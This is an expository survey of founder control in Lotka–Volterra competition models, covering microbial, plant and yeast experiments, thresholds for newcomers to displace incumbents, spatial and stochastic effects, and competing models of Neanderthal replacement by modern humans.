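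The vegetation is consistent with founder control but doesn't prove it. The annual and native grasses often grow within about 100 metres of each other, but in many patches they don't occur within ten metres. Founder control would produce this patchwork, because whichever species filled a patch first would keep it. Differences in the ground would produce it too, since the annuals tend to grow where grazing and people have disturbed the land and the natives where they haven't. Sowing a few seeds of each species into the other's patches, on ground with the same history, would help tell these explanations apart.

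### Communities of many microbes

Most microbes live among many species, and a whole community can have more than one stable state. *Emergence of alternative states in a synthetic human gut microbial community* (2025) demonstrates this with three common gut bacteria, both in a model and in a chemostat, a vessel with a steady flow of fresh nutrients. The state the community reached depended on its history. The paper proposes that this happens because the bacteria can switch between foods. When one species, *Blautia hydrogenotrophica*, feeds on glucose, it seems to compete strongly with *Roseburia intestinalis*, so the strength of competition depends on what each population is eating.

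By contrast, *Estimates of microbial community stability using relative invader growth rates are robust across levels of invader species richness* (2025) describes invasion tests in another bacterial community, where most of the five species tested grew faster than the established bacteria when they were rare. The exception was *Stenotrophomonas*, which failed only once when it invaded alone but ten times when other species invaded with it. A species that passes the usual test with a single newcomer may therefore still fail when several arrive together.

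In theory, several stable states should be common in large communities. Patro, Taylor and Goyal (2025), in *Emergent self-inhibition governs the landscape of stable states in complex ecosystems*, studied Lotka–Volterra equations for 100 species with randomly chosen competition coefficients. They give a formula for how much the coefficients must vary before more than one stable state is possible:

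standard deviation = (1 − average coefficient)/√(2 × number of species)

With 100 species and an average coefficient of 0.5, the threshold is about 0.035. At that level, nearly all the coefficients would lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so any two species on their own would coexist. But the whole community can still settle into different states, because a group of species that harm one another only slightly can together keep other groups out. Two stable states in a large community are therefore not evidence of founder control between any two of its members.

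When Patro and colleagues started the same community from many random mixtures, some of the states it could end up in were typically at least a hundred times as likely as others. States with a larger total mass of organisms were more likely.

Gene exchange between microbes may increase the number of stable states. *Emergence of alternative stable states in microbial communities undergoing horizontal gene transfer* (2025) simulated this exchange and found that it made two outcomes possible in many systems that would otherwise have had only one. These results show that alternative states are easy to produce in equations, but they don't show how often such states occur in living communities. The two experiments cover only one community each.

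### How the choice of species affects the count

The available figures for pairs of species measure somewhat different things:

| Organisms | Evidence | How often founder control occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Soil bacteria (Wright and Vetsigian) | Invasion tests on 153 pairs | 41% of pairs |
| Nectar yeasts (Grainger and colleagues) | Invasion tests on 32 combinations of pair and nectar | 41% of combinations, about half of them statistically clear |
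| Californian grasses (Song and colleagues) | Simulations from field measurements | 31% of species in two-species communities |
| Land plants in general (Adler and colleagues, 2018) | Niche overlap in 136 pairs | At most 23% of pairs |
| Flour beetles (Dallas and colleagues) | One pair, measured for one generation | Not shown |

The microbial figures are probably higher than a random sample of microbes would give. Wright and Vetsigian chose bacteria that make many antibiotics, took most of them from the same soil and grew them all on the same food. Grainger and colleagues chose yeasts from a habitat where earlier work had shown that early arrivals suppress late ones. Wright and Vetsigian expect similar results in other microbes that make substances useful only to their own strain, especially where the cells stay in place and rivals eat the same things.

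For plants, the bias probably runs the other way, because ecologists tend to measure species that they find growing together. Imagine 100 pairs of plants in a region, of which 30 would coexist, 30 have founder control and 40 have a fixed winner. In the last two groups, one species eventually disappears from each site, so perhaps only a tenth of those pairs still grow together. An ecologist who measured every pair still growing together would find 30 that coexist, three with founder control and four with a fixed winner. Founder control would account for 8% of the measured pairs, compared with 30% of all pairs in the region.

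Buche and colleagues accept that species from the same place are probably over-represented in their data. According to Grainger and colleagues, researchers in earlier tests of coexistence theory found signs of founder control, with rivals harming each other more than themselves, in an average of 17% of interactions. These researchers usually left those pairs out of their later analysis because they were trying to explain coexistence.

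The studies also cover a narrow range of habitats. Of the 84 studies in the 2026 review by Adler and colleagues, 49% dealt with grassland or similar plants, and most of the grassland work was on annuals in Mediterranean climates. Animals are the largest gap. The 953 pairs in Buche and colleagues' work include no animals, and Buche and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to species higher up the food chain.

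## How can newcomers overturn an established population?

Founder control protects the incumbents only against scarce newcomers. Newcomers can win by arriving in large enough numbers, all at once or in a steady stream, or by arriving after something has killed many of the incumbents. In each case, the sizes of the two populations end up on the newcomers' side of the separatrix. Geography, chance and evolution can also move the separatrix or remove it.

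The two equal rivals (carrying capacity 1,000, growth rate 1 a year, competition coefficient 1.5) show the arithmetic.

### One large landing

For the equal rivals, more than 1,000 newcomers must arrive at once to displace a full population of incumbents. The combined population is then more than twice the carrying capacity, so both groups crash, but the newcomers still outnumber the incumbents.

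Giometto, Nelson and Murray (2021), in *Antagonism between killer yeast strains as an experimental model*, tested for such a threshold. They engineered two strains of baker's yeast to make different toxins, each harmless to its own producer and deadly to the other strain. Adding galactose increased the output of one toxin, and adding copper increased the other. They first measured how fast each killer strain displaced harmless yeast, then used those measurements to predict the contest between the two killers. In a well-mixed culture, the newcomer should gain ground only if its share of the cells exceeds

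incumbent's killing strength / (incumbent's killing strength + newcomer's killing strength)

If the newcomer's toxin is three times as strong as the established strain's, the newcomer needs more than a quarter of the cells to win. The measured thresholds agreed with the predictions across the galactose and copper levels tested. So a strain that would win from equal numbers still fails if too few of its cells arrive.

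### After a disaster

Suppose a disaster leaves 300 incumbents, and 350 newcomers then arrive. The newcomers win, but slowly. Both populations grow at first, because there is room for a mixed population of 800, and the incumbents take nearly nineteen years to fall to about 15.

The newcomers have to come soon after the disaster, because the incumbents recover. If no one else arrives, the 300 incumbents grow to 350 in about twelve weeks, 538 in a year and 896 in three years. The number of newcomers needed to displace them rises at the same rate.

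A small group that arrives right after the disaster may grow at first and still die out. Ten newcomers beside 300 incumbents increase to roughly 15 over about eighteen months. By then the incumbents have passed 667, the number above which a scarce newcomer cannot grow, so the newcomers decline and die out.

Lasting losses do more damage than a single disaster. If hunting removes a fraction m of the incumbents each year and spares the newcomers, the incumbents settle at 1,000 × (1 − m). Once m exceeds one third, they settle below 667, and even a few newcomers can increase and take over. There is then no separatrix for as long as the hunting continues.

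### A steady inflow

Newcomers may also keep arriving from a source that the contest doesn't affect, as when ships keep bringing animals to an island or people keep deploying new AI systems. To include this inflow, add a constant I, the number of arrivals per year, to the newcomers' equation:

dN2/dt = N2 (1 − (N2 + 1.5 N1)/1,000) + I

The incumbents' equation stays the same, so as long as they survive, they stop changing when N1 = 1,000 − 1.5 N2. Putting this into the newcomers' equation and setting their growth to zero gives

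I = 0.5 N2 − 0.00125 N2²

The right-hand side is the number of newcomers that competition removes each year, after allowing for births. It rises at first as newcomers are added, because more newcomers means more deaths. But newcomers also reduce the number of incumbents, so beyond a certain point each extra newcomer improves conditions for the other newcomers. The maximum is 50 a year, when there are 200 newcomers and 700 incumbents.

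If fewer than 50 arrive each year, the newcomers remain a minority. If more than 50 arrive, no balance with surviving incumbents exists, and the newcomers take over from any starting numbers:

| Newcomers arriving per year | Incumbents in the long run | Newcomers in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 968 | 21 |
| 30 | 890 | 74 |
| 49 | 742 | 172 |
| 51 | 0 | 1,049 |

The first three rows assume that the place starts with 1,000 incumbents and no newcomers. The incumbents survive at 49 newcomers a year but not at 51. This would be hard to predict from the population sizes beforehand, because at 49 a year the incumbents still outnumber the newcomers by more than four to one.

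Takeover is slow when the inflow is only just above the threshold. At 60 newcomers a year, there are about 200 newcomers and 710 incumbents after 14 years, and the numbers become equal only after about 36 years. Once the inflow stops, the larger population wins, so the incumbents recover if it stops before that point. By then, more than 2,000 newcomers have arrived, twice as many as would have been needed in a single landing.

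An inflow below the threshold also makes the incumbents easier to displace by other means. With 40 newcomers arriving each year, the incumbents settle at 834, alongside 111 newcomers. The saddle point moves from 400 of each to 566 incumbents and 289 newcomers, so a smaller disaster or a smaller extra landing can push the two populations past it.

Stronger mutual harm raises the threshold, but only up to a limit. If both competition coefficients equal α, the threshold is 1,000 × (α − 1)/(4(α + 1)) a year, which is 125 when α is 3, 200 when α is 9, and always below 250. The threshold is limited because stronger mutual harm also makes the newcomers already present more harmful to the incumbents.

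The effect of the newcomers' growth rate, r2, depends again on whether their carrying capacity rises with it. In the K form, r2 multiplies the losses from crowding, so the threshold is 50 × r2. In Verhulst's form, where the crowding terms stay fixed, the same steps give 200 × (1.5 − r2)² for r2 up to 1.5, and zero beyond that:

| Newcomers' growth rate, r2 | Inflow needed if carrying capacity stays fixed | Inflow needed if carrying capacity rises with r2 |
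|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 a year | 50 a year |
| 1.2 | 60 a year | 18 a year |
| 1.4 | 70 a year | 2 a year |
| 2 | 100 a year | Any |
| 10 | 500 a year | Any |

An established population that could survive a single burst of very fast newcomers, however large, can therefore still lose to a steady inflow of them. In the K form, though, faster-growing newcomers need a larger inflow to win.

### What bird releases show

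Settlers deliberately introduced foreign birds to New Zealand, and records survive of 496 introductions of 79 species. Veltman and colleagues (1996) analyzed these records and found that the number of times a species was introduced was the best predictor of whether it became established (cited in Korniss and Caraco, *Spatial Dynamics of Invasion*). Only 20% of the species became established, and most species introduced four times or fewer failed.

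This agrees with the idea that continued arrivals can overcome resistance, but it doesn't show that the inflow has to pass a threshold. Even if each release had the same small chance of success and failed releases left nothing behind, more releases would make success more likely. With a 5% chance per release, at least one success would occur 19% of the time with four releases and 64% of the time with twenty. The birds may also have failed for reasons unrelated to competitors, such as not finding mates.

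To separate these explanations, we would need to know whether earlier arrivals were still alive when later ones came. In the inflow equation, newcomers win because survivors accumulate and gradually reduce the incumbent population. If each arrival is instead an independent chance, earlier failures don't make later arrivals more likely to succeed.

### Why a border matters more than a head count

All the thresholds so far assume that the two populations mix evenly, but in a large landscape animals mostly meet their neighbours. If newcomers fill one valley and incumbents fill the surrounding country, the two populations compete only along the border between them, and incumbents 100 km away don't help resist the newcomers there.

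In *The effect of random dispersal on competitive exclusion*, Girardin (2019) argues that success should then mean gaining territory. Mathematicians add random movement to each Lotka–Volterra equation and look for a front, a border zone that keeps its shape while moving at a constant speed. The front's direction shows which population is displacing the other. The calculation doesn't use the populations' total sizes, because away from the border each population is at its carrying capacity, however much land it holds.

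In a small habitat, animals mix fast enough for head counts to decide the winner. *Nucleation beyond Equilibrium* (Lequin, Biroli and Scalliet, 2026) gives a formula for the habitat size above which this stops being true. The formula measures length in units of √(D/r), where D is how fast animals spread at random. If D is 1 square kilometre a year and r is 1 a year, the unit is 1 km. For the two equal rivals, the formula then gives a threshold of about 14 km across.

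### How large a foothold must be

A straight border between the two equal rivals stands still if they are equally mobile. A curved border doesn't. Around a circular patch of newcomers, each stretch of the edge faces more incumbents than newcomers, because the incumbents surround it. In Lequin and colleagues' theory, the edge of a patch of radius R moves outwards at a speed of

c − D/R

where c is the speed of a straight border, counted as positive if the newcomers advance. For equal rivals c is zero, so every patch shrinks. Its area falls by 2πD a year, or about 6.3 square kilometres in this example, whatever its size. A patch with a radius of 30 km would take about 450 years to disappear.

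If the newcomers are stronger, c is positive, and a patch of them spreads without limit if its radius is above the critical radius, D/c. A smaller patch shrinks. For example, Lequin and colleagues calculate a critical radius of 31 units (31 km here) when each newcomer slows the incumbents' growth as much as 2.05 incumbents do, and each incumbent slows the newcomers' growth as much as 1.95 newcomers do.

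In a well-mixed place with the same coefficients, newcomers would need to number about 905 for every 1,000 incumbents, so a larger established population would take more newcomers to overturn. On open land, a foothold of about 3,000 square kilometres is enough whether the incumbents hold a province or a continent. But if the newcomers are weaker, no finite foothold is enough as long as incumbents surround it.

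Doubling a small competitive advantage roughly doubles the border's speed and so halves the critical radius. Increasing the harm on both sides by the same amount slows the border and enlarges the critical radius, because the two populations kill or starve each other so thoroughly that the zone between them is nearly empty. Few rivals then meet, so the stronger population has little chance to use its advantage. Giometto and colleagues saw such an empty strip between their killer yeasts on solid surfaces, where the stronger strain also had to exceed a critical patch size to invade.

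In simpler equations that follow only one population, a strip of newcomers dies out if it is shorter than a critical length and spreads if it is longer. *On a reaction-diffusion system modeling strong competition between two mosquito populations* (2025) discusses critical sizes in connection with replacing one mosquito population with another.

Korniss and Caraco simulated how many small arrivals might give a newcomer a foothold. In their grid model, two plant species compete for sites left vacant by deaths. Both species die at the same rate, but the newcomer spreads at a rate of 0.8 and the incumbent at 0.7. If the plants mixed evenly, the newcomer would win from any starting numbers. On the grid, a site that opens beside a lone newcomer usually has more incumbents around it, so an incumbent usually fills it. Most small clusters of newcomers shrink and vanish, but eventually one grows large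 enough by chance to spread.

In the evenly mixed version, cutting the arrival rate tenfold delays the takeover by only a fixed amount. In the grid model, when arrivals are rare, the same cut makes the average wait for a successful cluster ten times as long. The wait is very unpredictable, with a standard deviation about as large as its mean. No arrival rate is safe in this model, but a low enough rate makes takeover unlikely within the period that matters.

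### Mobility and the direction of the border

If two rival populations differ only in mobility, the border between them moves and the more mobile one gains ground. Kenne (2026) proved this in *Complete characterization of the sign of the wave speed* for every difference in mobility and every strength of competition that gives founder control. Nakamura and Ogiwara had previously proved it for only part of that range.

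Kenne proves which population advances without calculating the border's speed. The speed changes smoothly as mobility or competition changes, so the border could reverse direction only by passing through a case where it stands still. Kenne shows that it can't stand still if the mobilities differ. In one case with a known exact solution, the more mobile population advances, so it must advance in all the others.

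The result is surprising because most animals that wander into enemy territory die there, so staying together would seem a better way to hold ground and then expand. Mathematicians call the theorem "Unity is not strength". Girardin contrasts it with an earlier result for uneven land where animals compete as strongly with their own species as with the other. There the less mobile population wins, because fewer of its members leave the good areas. Uneven land can also stop the border between two populations from moving, so that both keep their territories.

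Greater mobility can outweigh a disadvantage in strength. Girardin and Nadin (2015), in *Travelling waves for diffusive and strongly competitive systems*, worked out the balance for extremely strong competition, when the two populations barely overlap. The newcomers advance if

(D2/D1) × (r2/r1) > h²

Here D2/D1 is the newcomers' mobility relative to the incumbents', and r2/r1 is their relative growth rate. The last term, h, compares how much a full population of each side lowers the other's growth per head, and is above 1 if the incumbents do more harm. Newcomers that suffer twice as much harm as they cause can still advance if they grow at the same rate as the incumbents and are more than four times as mobile.

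Faster growth helps the newcomers if h stays fixed, but h can change with the growth rate. In the K form, with equal carrying capacities and competition coefficients, doubling r2 also doubles the harm the newcomers suffer, so they must be more than twice as mobile as the incumbents to advance. In Verhulst's form, with equal crowding terms, doubling r2 doubles the number of newcomers the land can hold, and so doubles the harm they do. They then advance even if they are just over one eighth as mobile as the incumbents.

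At ordinary strengths of competition, though, Nakamura and Ogiwara's limit on what mobility can reverse still applies.

### When each individual has few neighbours

Models of fronts treat population density as a smooth quantity, but a plant has a whole number of neighbours of each species. In *An explicitly spatial version of the Lotka–Volterra model with interspecific competition*, Neuhauser and Pacala (1999) studied how this affects founder control. In their model, individuals fill every site of an infinite grid. Each dies at a rate that depends on its neighbours, and a neighbour's offspring immediately replaces it.

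When individuals interact over long distances, the model behaves like the ordinary equations, with founder control whenever both competition coefficients exceed 1. (The two species produce equal numbers of offspring here.) With N neighbours each, Neuhauser and Pacala proved that species 1 takes over whenever both coefficients exceed 1 and

α12 − 1 < (α21 − 1)/N

Suppose α12 is 1.05, α21 is 1.5 and each plant has eight neighbours. The left side is 0.05 and the right side is 0.0625, so species 1 wins. In a well-mixed population, the same coefficients would give founder control, and species 1 would increase only if it made up more than one eleventh of the population, about 9%. On the grid, a single member of species 1 makes up 12.5% of the neighbourhood of each plant beside it, so it is already above that threshold locally.

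The theorem therefore shows that local interaction shrinks the range of coefficients that gives founder control. Neuhauser and Pacala believe, but didn't prove, that local interaction removes founder control completely. In Durrett and Levin's simulations of bacteria on a grid, each toxin strength had one winner, which is consistent with that belief.

This result can be reconciled with Korniss and Caraco's model, in which local competition protects the incumbents from a stronger newcomer, because the two models have different starting conditions. Neuhauser and Pacala assume that infinitely many members of the winning species are scattered over the grid from the start, so some of them will form a large cluster by chance. Korniss and Caraco start with none and measure how long such a cluster takes to form. In both models, the stronger competitor eventually takes over if the landscape is large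 enough and there are enough newcomers. Local competition then only delays the incumbents' loss, though the delay can be long.

Neuhauser and Pacala's theorem does not determine which side wins when the two coefficients are equal, as they are for the two equal rivals.

### How large a lead is safe from chance?

Random births and deaths can carry a population across the separatrix when the two sides are close in number. For the two equal rivals near the saddle point, chance shifts the gap between them by about 40 each year, while competition keeps widening it. Together, these yearly shifts affect the outcome as much as a single random change to the initial gap with a standard deviation of about 63. A lead of 63 therefore gives the larger population about an 84% chance of winning, and a lead of 150 gives it about 99%.

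If both populations were a hundred times as large, the lead needed for a 99% chance of winning would be only ten times as large, or about 1,500 out of 80,000. The separatrix is therefore sharper in larger populations. When Giometto and colleagues repeatedly started yeast cultures near an even split, some runs moved towards one winner and some towards the other.

*Majority consensus thresholds in competitive Lotka–Volterra populations* (Függer, Nowak and Rybicki, 2024) examines how the lead a population needs to win reliably depends on the way rivals kill each other. This matters to engineers who build circuits out of bacteria, because they want the initially more numerous strain to win dependably, so that a small difference becomes a clear signal. The paper defines a win as reliable if its probability is at least 1 − 1/n, where n is the total number of cells at the start.

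Some bacteria burst to release their toxin, so a fight can kill both the attacker and its victim. Other bacteria secrete a toxin or puncture a neighbour and survive. For two strains with identical birth, death and fighting rates, and no fighting within a strain, the lead needed for a reliable win is as follows, leaving out constant factors:

| Result of a fight | Lead that is too small | Lead that is large enough | The two leads for a billion cells |
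|---|---|---|---|
| Both die | √(log n) | (log n)² | About 5 and 900 |
| One dies | √n | √(n log n) | About 32,000 and 170,000 |

The last column uses base-2 logarithms and shows only the scale, because the constant factors depend on the birth, death and fighting rates.

The difference arises because a fight changes the lead only when one fighter survives. If 510 cells face 490 and both fighters die, 509 face 489, and the lead is still 20. Such fights use up the smaller population without changing the lead, so only chance births and other deaths can change it. If only one fighter dies, each fight moves the lead up or down by one, like a coin toss. The number of fights is roughly proportional to n, so together they typically shift the lead by an amount proportional to √n.

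These results describe cells that multiply freely and fight only the other strain. Chance matters more when cells also fight their own strain. Függer and colleagues show that if cells kill members of their own strain as readily as rivals, the larger population's chance of winning equals its share of the total, so 510 cells facing 490 would win 51% of the time. This case corresponds to a competition coefficient of 1, where founder control ends. The researchers leave open how the necessary lead changes as fighting within each strain weakens.

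### When the incumbents lose their resistance

The competition coefficients can change as the rivals evolve. *Eco-Evolutionary Buffering* (Wittmann and Fukami, 2018) describes how an incumbent's success could weaken its defences. For instance, bacteria that resist a rival's toxin often grow more slowly. When the rival is rare, most incumbents never meet it, so those without resistance leave more offspring. Members of the rare species meet incumbents all the time, so the resistant ones do best.

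Their model divides a landscape into many small patches with room for k individuals each. Both species harm each other equally, and each has a sensitive and a resistant type. Resistance has a cost c. Sensitive individuals lose a fraction ds of their reproductive success if rivals fill the whole patch, and proportionally less if there are fewer rivals. For resistant individuals, the loss is dr. A very rare species can spread if

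k < (ds + dr)/(c + dr)

With the values Wittmann and Fukami use most often (c = 0.05, ds = 0.5 and dr = 0.01), a resistant newcomer can increase in patches of up to eight individuals. In a patch of six with one newcomer, the five incumbents have lost their resistance, and each has a reproductive success of 1 − 0.5/6, or about 0.92. A resistant newcomer has 1 − 0.05 − 0.01 × 5/6, or about 0.94, so it increases relative to the incumbents. A sensitive newcomer has about 0.58.

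In larger patches, one newcomer does too little harm to the incumbents around it, so the rare species has to start above a minimum frequency that rises with patch size. If each species had only one type, neither could invade the other when rare.

When rare species can recover this way, both species persist in the region, even though the more common one in a patch tends to keep it. Less movement between patches helps both persist. The newcomers don't necessarily take over, because they start to lose their own resistance as they become common. In some runs, the two species alternate as the more common one.

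Wittmann and Fukami's evidence comes from a model, and their result depends on evolution keeping up with changes in population size. Yeast can evolve that fast. In Giometto and colleagues' experiments on surfaces, some mutants resisted the rival's toxin and others killed less effectively, which changed the strengths that had determined the critical size.

### Predators that hold the incumbents down

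A predator can remove founder control without changing how its prey compete. Schreiber's 1998 theorem covers any number of competing species under founder control, each with a predator that eats nothing else. If the predators' death rates are low enough, all the species persist. A predator with a low death rate can live on few prey, so it keeps its prey scarce.

Suppose each of the two equal rivals has such a predator, which needs 200 prey to maintain its numbers. Population 1's predator then multiplies until population 1 falls from 1,000 to an average of about 200. Those 200 crowd population 2 only as much as 300 of its own members would. A few members of population 2 can therefore increase at a rate of 0.7 a year, whereas before they shrank at 0.5. The same is true with the populations swapped, so neither can keep the other out.

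Under founder control, every competitor needs its own predator. If population 1 has none, it can still fill the place and exclude a scarce rival. With dominance, by contrast, earlier work cited by Schreiber shows that one fewer predator than competitors can be enough, because the weakest competitor doesn't need to be held down.

Coexistence of this kind ends if either predator dies out. If population 1 loses its predator while both prey are at 200, it grows towards 700, where it would level off if population 2 stayed at 200. Once it reaches 667, competition alone stops population 2 from growing, and the remaining predator is still eating it. Population 2 then declines, its predator starves, and population 1 rises to 1,000. Schreiber proves that, with any number of competitors, removing one predator leaves only the species it ate.

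## Why did being there first not save the Neanderthals?

Neanderthals had lived in Europe for at least 300,000 years when modern humans arrived about 45,000 years ago, and the Neanderthals disappeared within about 5,000 years (Stanford News, 2016). In the best-known attempt to explain this with competition equations, a smaller group of newcomers can replace a larger established population if the newcomers have a more advanced culture. But founder control may never have protected the Neanderthals, and other models reproduce their replacement without giving the newcomers any advantage.

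### Letting carrying capacity depend on culture

William Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki published the model in 2016. They gave each population in the Lotka–Volterra equations a level of culture, such as the number or sophistication of its tools. A larger population innovates more, which raises its level of culture, and a higher level raises its carrying capacity. A population living alone can therefore settle in either of two stable states, small with a simple culture or large with an advanced one.

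The same three researchers and two colleagues simplified this in *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals* (Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues, 2018). They measure culture by the number of people who have some useful skill, such as making very small stone blades. Neanderthals are population 1 and modern humans are population 2. The growth equations are the usual ones, except that each population's carrying capacity is low while it has few skilled people and jumps to a high value once their number reaches a threshold. Each newborn copies a random member of its own population, so births don't change the skilled share. Skilled people lose the skill at a rate γ and unskilled people discover it at a rate δ, so the share moves towards δ/(γ + δ).

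This link between numbers and culture can produce founder control even when each group limits the other's growth less than its own. Suppose a region can hold 200 people with a simple culture or 1,000 with an advanced one, both competition coefficients are 0.5, and both growth rates are 1% a year. If 1,000 Neanderthals have the advanced culture, they limit modern humans' growth as much as 500 modern humans would. A small group of modern humans has too few skilled members to reach the higher carrying capacity, so its numbers change by 1% × (1 − 500/200), or −1.5% a year. A small group of Neanderthals among 1,000 modern humans would shrink just as fast. If the carrying capacity were fixed at 1,000 for both, either group would grow when rare.

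In general, this happens when the competition coefficient is greater than the low carrying capacity divided by the high one, which is 0.2 here. This is the usual condition for founder control, except that a population's carrying capacity now depends on whether it is already established.

### A small band crosses the threshold

If the Neanderthals have the simple culture instead, there are only 200 of them, and they compete with modern humans only as much as 100 modern humans would. A few equally unskilled modern humans can then grow at 0.5% a year, but they don't replace the Neanderthals, and the two populations settle at 133 each.

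To replace the Neanderthals, the modern humans need enough skilled people to reach the higher carrying capacity. Let the threshold be 150 skilled people, and let half of any long-settled population be skilled. The 200 Neanderthals then have 100 skilled people, too few to reach it. Now 160 modern humans arrive, all of them skilled. If 0.1% of skilled people lose the skill each year and 0.1% of unskilled people discover it, solving the equations numerically gives:

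| Years after arrival | Neanderthals | Modern humans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 160 |
| 100 | 133 | 317 |
| 200 | 75 | 536 |
| 300 | 31 | 745 |
| 400 | 10 | 883 |

The newcomers win even though they start outnumbered. If only half of the 160 had the skill, they would stay below the threshold and the two populations would settle at 133 each. An ordinary group with half its members skilled would need 300 people to replace the Neanderthals.

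The band of modern humans also has to grow before it loses its lead in skills. At first it grows by 0.74% a year, much faster than it loses the skill. If the yearly rates of losing and discovering the skill were both 5% instead of 0.1%, the number of skilled people would fall below 150 within two years, and the modern humans would end up coexisting with the Neanderthals. Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki likewise found replacement more likely when populations grow faster than their cultures change.

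Popular Archaeology's *Study suggests how modern humans drove Neanderthals to extinction* also describes a version of the model in which a cultural advantage makes modern humans more competitive, which in turn increases their cultural advantage. This feedback lowered the number of modern humans needed to replace the Neanderthals. In the example, suppose better hunting raised the harm each modern human did from 0.5 to 1.2, while the harm from each Neanderthal stayed at 0.5. Modern humans would then win from any starting numbers, even if both carrying capacities stayed at 200.

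Across a whole landscape, Wakano and colleagues find that replacement can come in two waves. A thin population of modern humans with few skilled members spreads first, because competition is weak enough for the two species to coexist. A second wave follows if modern humans reach the higher culture and the Neanderthals don't. The first wave's minimum speed is

2√(D2 r2 (1 − α21 K1/K2))

where D2 measures how far modern humans move at random. The expression in the inner bracket, multiplied by r2, is their growth when rare. With the coefficients and carrying capacities from the example, competition slows the wave by about 29% compared with a spread into empty land.

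Wakano and colleagues cite estimates that modern humans advanced into Neanderthal territory at 0.4 to 0.5 km a year. Later hunter-gatherers recolonising Europe after the coldest part of the last ice age spread at an estimated 0.4 to 1.1 km a year. The difference is consistent with Neanderthals slowing the earlier advance, but the ranges overlap and the estimates come from different periods.

### Did modern humans have the better culture?

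The model works only if larger populations support more advanced cultures and modern humans had such a culture when they competed with Neanderthals. The first condition is plausible because a large group has more inventors and is less likely to lose a skill when a few experts die. But a 2016 study of hunter-gatherers found no correlation between population size and the number of tool types. Aoki replies, as do Wakano and colleagues, that all the groups in the sample may have been near the same one of the two stable states. That is possible, but it means that a missing correlation can't count against the model.

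The second is disputed. Many archaeologists think modern humans were technologically ahead. Others see no substantial difference between the two groups in the archaeological record and attribute the replacement to modern humans' greater numbers. Wakano and colleagues cite *Neandertals revised* (Roebroeks and Soressi, 2016) as an example of this view.

Timing is also a problem for the cultural explanation. In *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, Kolodny and Feldman (2017) point out that archaeologists can't tell the two species' tools apart in the Levant, the eastern Mediterranean region where the species met before modern humans spread into Europe. More elaborate tools and art appear in Europe around the time of the replacement, but the full set appears 10,000 to 20,000 years later in Siberia, East Asia and the ancient landmass of Australia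 and New Guinea. Kolodny and Feldman, who is also an author of the cultural model, suggest that contact and expansion into new places may have caused the cultural change, rather than the reverse.

### Replacement by migration and chance

Kolodny and Feldman's model gives neither species an advantage. Europe holds a fixed number of bands, all Neanderthal at first. At each step one band dies out, and a copy of another band, chosen at random, usually takes its place, but occasionally a band of modern humans from Africa does. As long as migration goes only from Africa to Europe, modern humans eventually take over, however rarely they arrive. This is because more of them can come if they die out in Europe, while the Neanderthals have no population elsewhere to replace them.

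Suppose there are 100 bands with equal prospects, and one is a newly established band of modern humans. Its descendants have a 1% chance of eventually filling Europe. If 300 such bands establish themselves one after another, each after the last has died out, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%. The inflow doesn't have to exceed any threshold, because competition doesn't work against the rarer species. Under founder control, each new band would have had less than a 1% chance.

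The time to replacement rises with roughly the square of the number of bands, so doubling the number of bands makes it about four times as long. Kolodny and Feldman tested whether replacement by chance could have happened within 12,000 years of coexistence. For 5,000 people in bands of 50, they could reject the model only if each territory changed hands less than about once in 500 years. In some recent traditional societies, groups replace one another at rates of 2% to 30% per generation, or about once in 80 to 1,250 years, but these were mostly large farming groups and are an uncertain guide to Ice Age bands. If coexistence lasted only 5,000 years, each territory would have had to change hands at least about once in 200 years, which makes chance alone a less plausible explanation.

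The result holds even if Neanderthals also migrate into Africa. If both species migrate at the same rate per band, modern humans' odds of winning are roughly the square of the ratio of their population to the Neanderthals'. In one set of runs, Africa had ten times as many bands as Europe, and the Neanderthals had an even chance only when each of their bands was about a hundred times as likely to migrate as a modern human band.

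Kolodny and Feldman add that a small advantage might not have saved the Neanderthals, because chance can outweigh small advantages in small populations. By the same reasoning, weak founder control might have given them little protection against repeated arrivals of modern humans.

Better archaeological evidence could test their model. In some runs, modern humans become common in Europe and then decline before taking over, which would be very unlikely if they had a strong advantage. There are hints of such a history. Modern humans were in the Levant by about 120,000 years ago, and DNA indicates that they interbred with Neanderthals roughly 100,000 years ago. But founder control could also explain why early arrivals failed to spread.

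*A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (2025) describes how Neanderthals could have disappeared without either population dying out. In the model, small groups of modern humans repeatedly join Neanderthal communities and interbreed with them. If each round of immigration replaced 2% of a community's genes, about 13% of its original genes would remain after 100 rounds. The Lotka–Volterra equations can't represent this mixing, because they treat every individual as belonging to one population or the other.

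### Food, climate and inbreeding

*Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (Timmermann, 2020) compares several explanations in one simulation. Neanderthals and modern humans move across a map with changing temperature, rainfall and vegetation, compete for the same food and occasionally interbreed. Timmermann could switch each process on or off. The simulation produced a realistic extinction only when modern humans were considerably better at exploiting scarce food. Abrupt climate changes had important regional effects, especially in northern Europe, but weren't the main cause of the global extinction.

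That is evidence against climate as the main cause, but weaker evidence for the size of the newcomers' advantage. Timmermann chose the size of that advantage in the model and checked whether the Neanderthals died out at the right time, so the main evidence for it is the extinction.

An earlier study, *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (Banks, d'Errico and colleagues, 2008), combined archaeological sites with climate simulations and found that Neanderthals and modern humans used similar environments. It also attributed the shrinking Neanderthal range to competition, not climate. But sharing an environment does not by itself produce founder control.

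The climate evidence also varies by region. Neanderthals seem to have recovered from earlier cold periods, and Wakano and colleagues note that they may have been most numerous in Germany just before modern humans arrived. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* (2025) finds that the area suitable for Neanderthals stayed stable or grew while their population fell, and suggests that they had become trapped in separate pockets. But in a simulation of Iberia from 50,000 to 38,000 years ago, Neanderthals were highly sensitive to swings between warm and cold. Archaeology Magazine reported in December 2025 that they never met modern humans in most runs of the simulation. If the two never met in Iberia, competition can't have caused the Neanderthals' extinction there.

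Neanderthals might have died out just because there were so few of them. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, modelled Neanderthals with the same abilities as modern humans and found that inbreeding, bad luck and the difficulties of being scarce could account for their disappearance.

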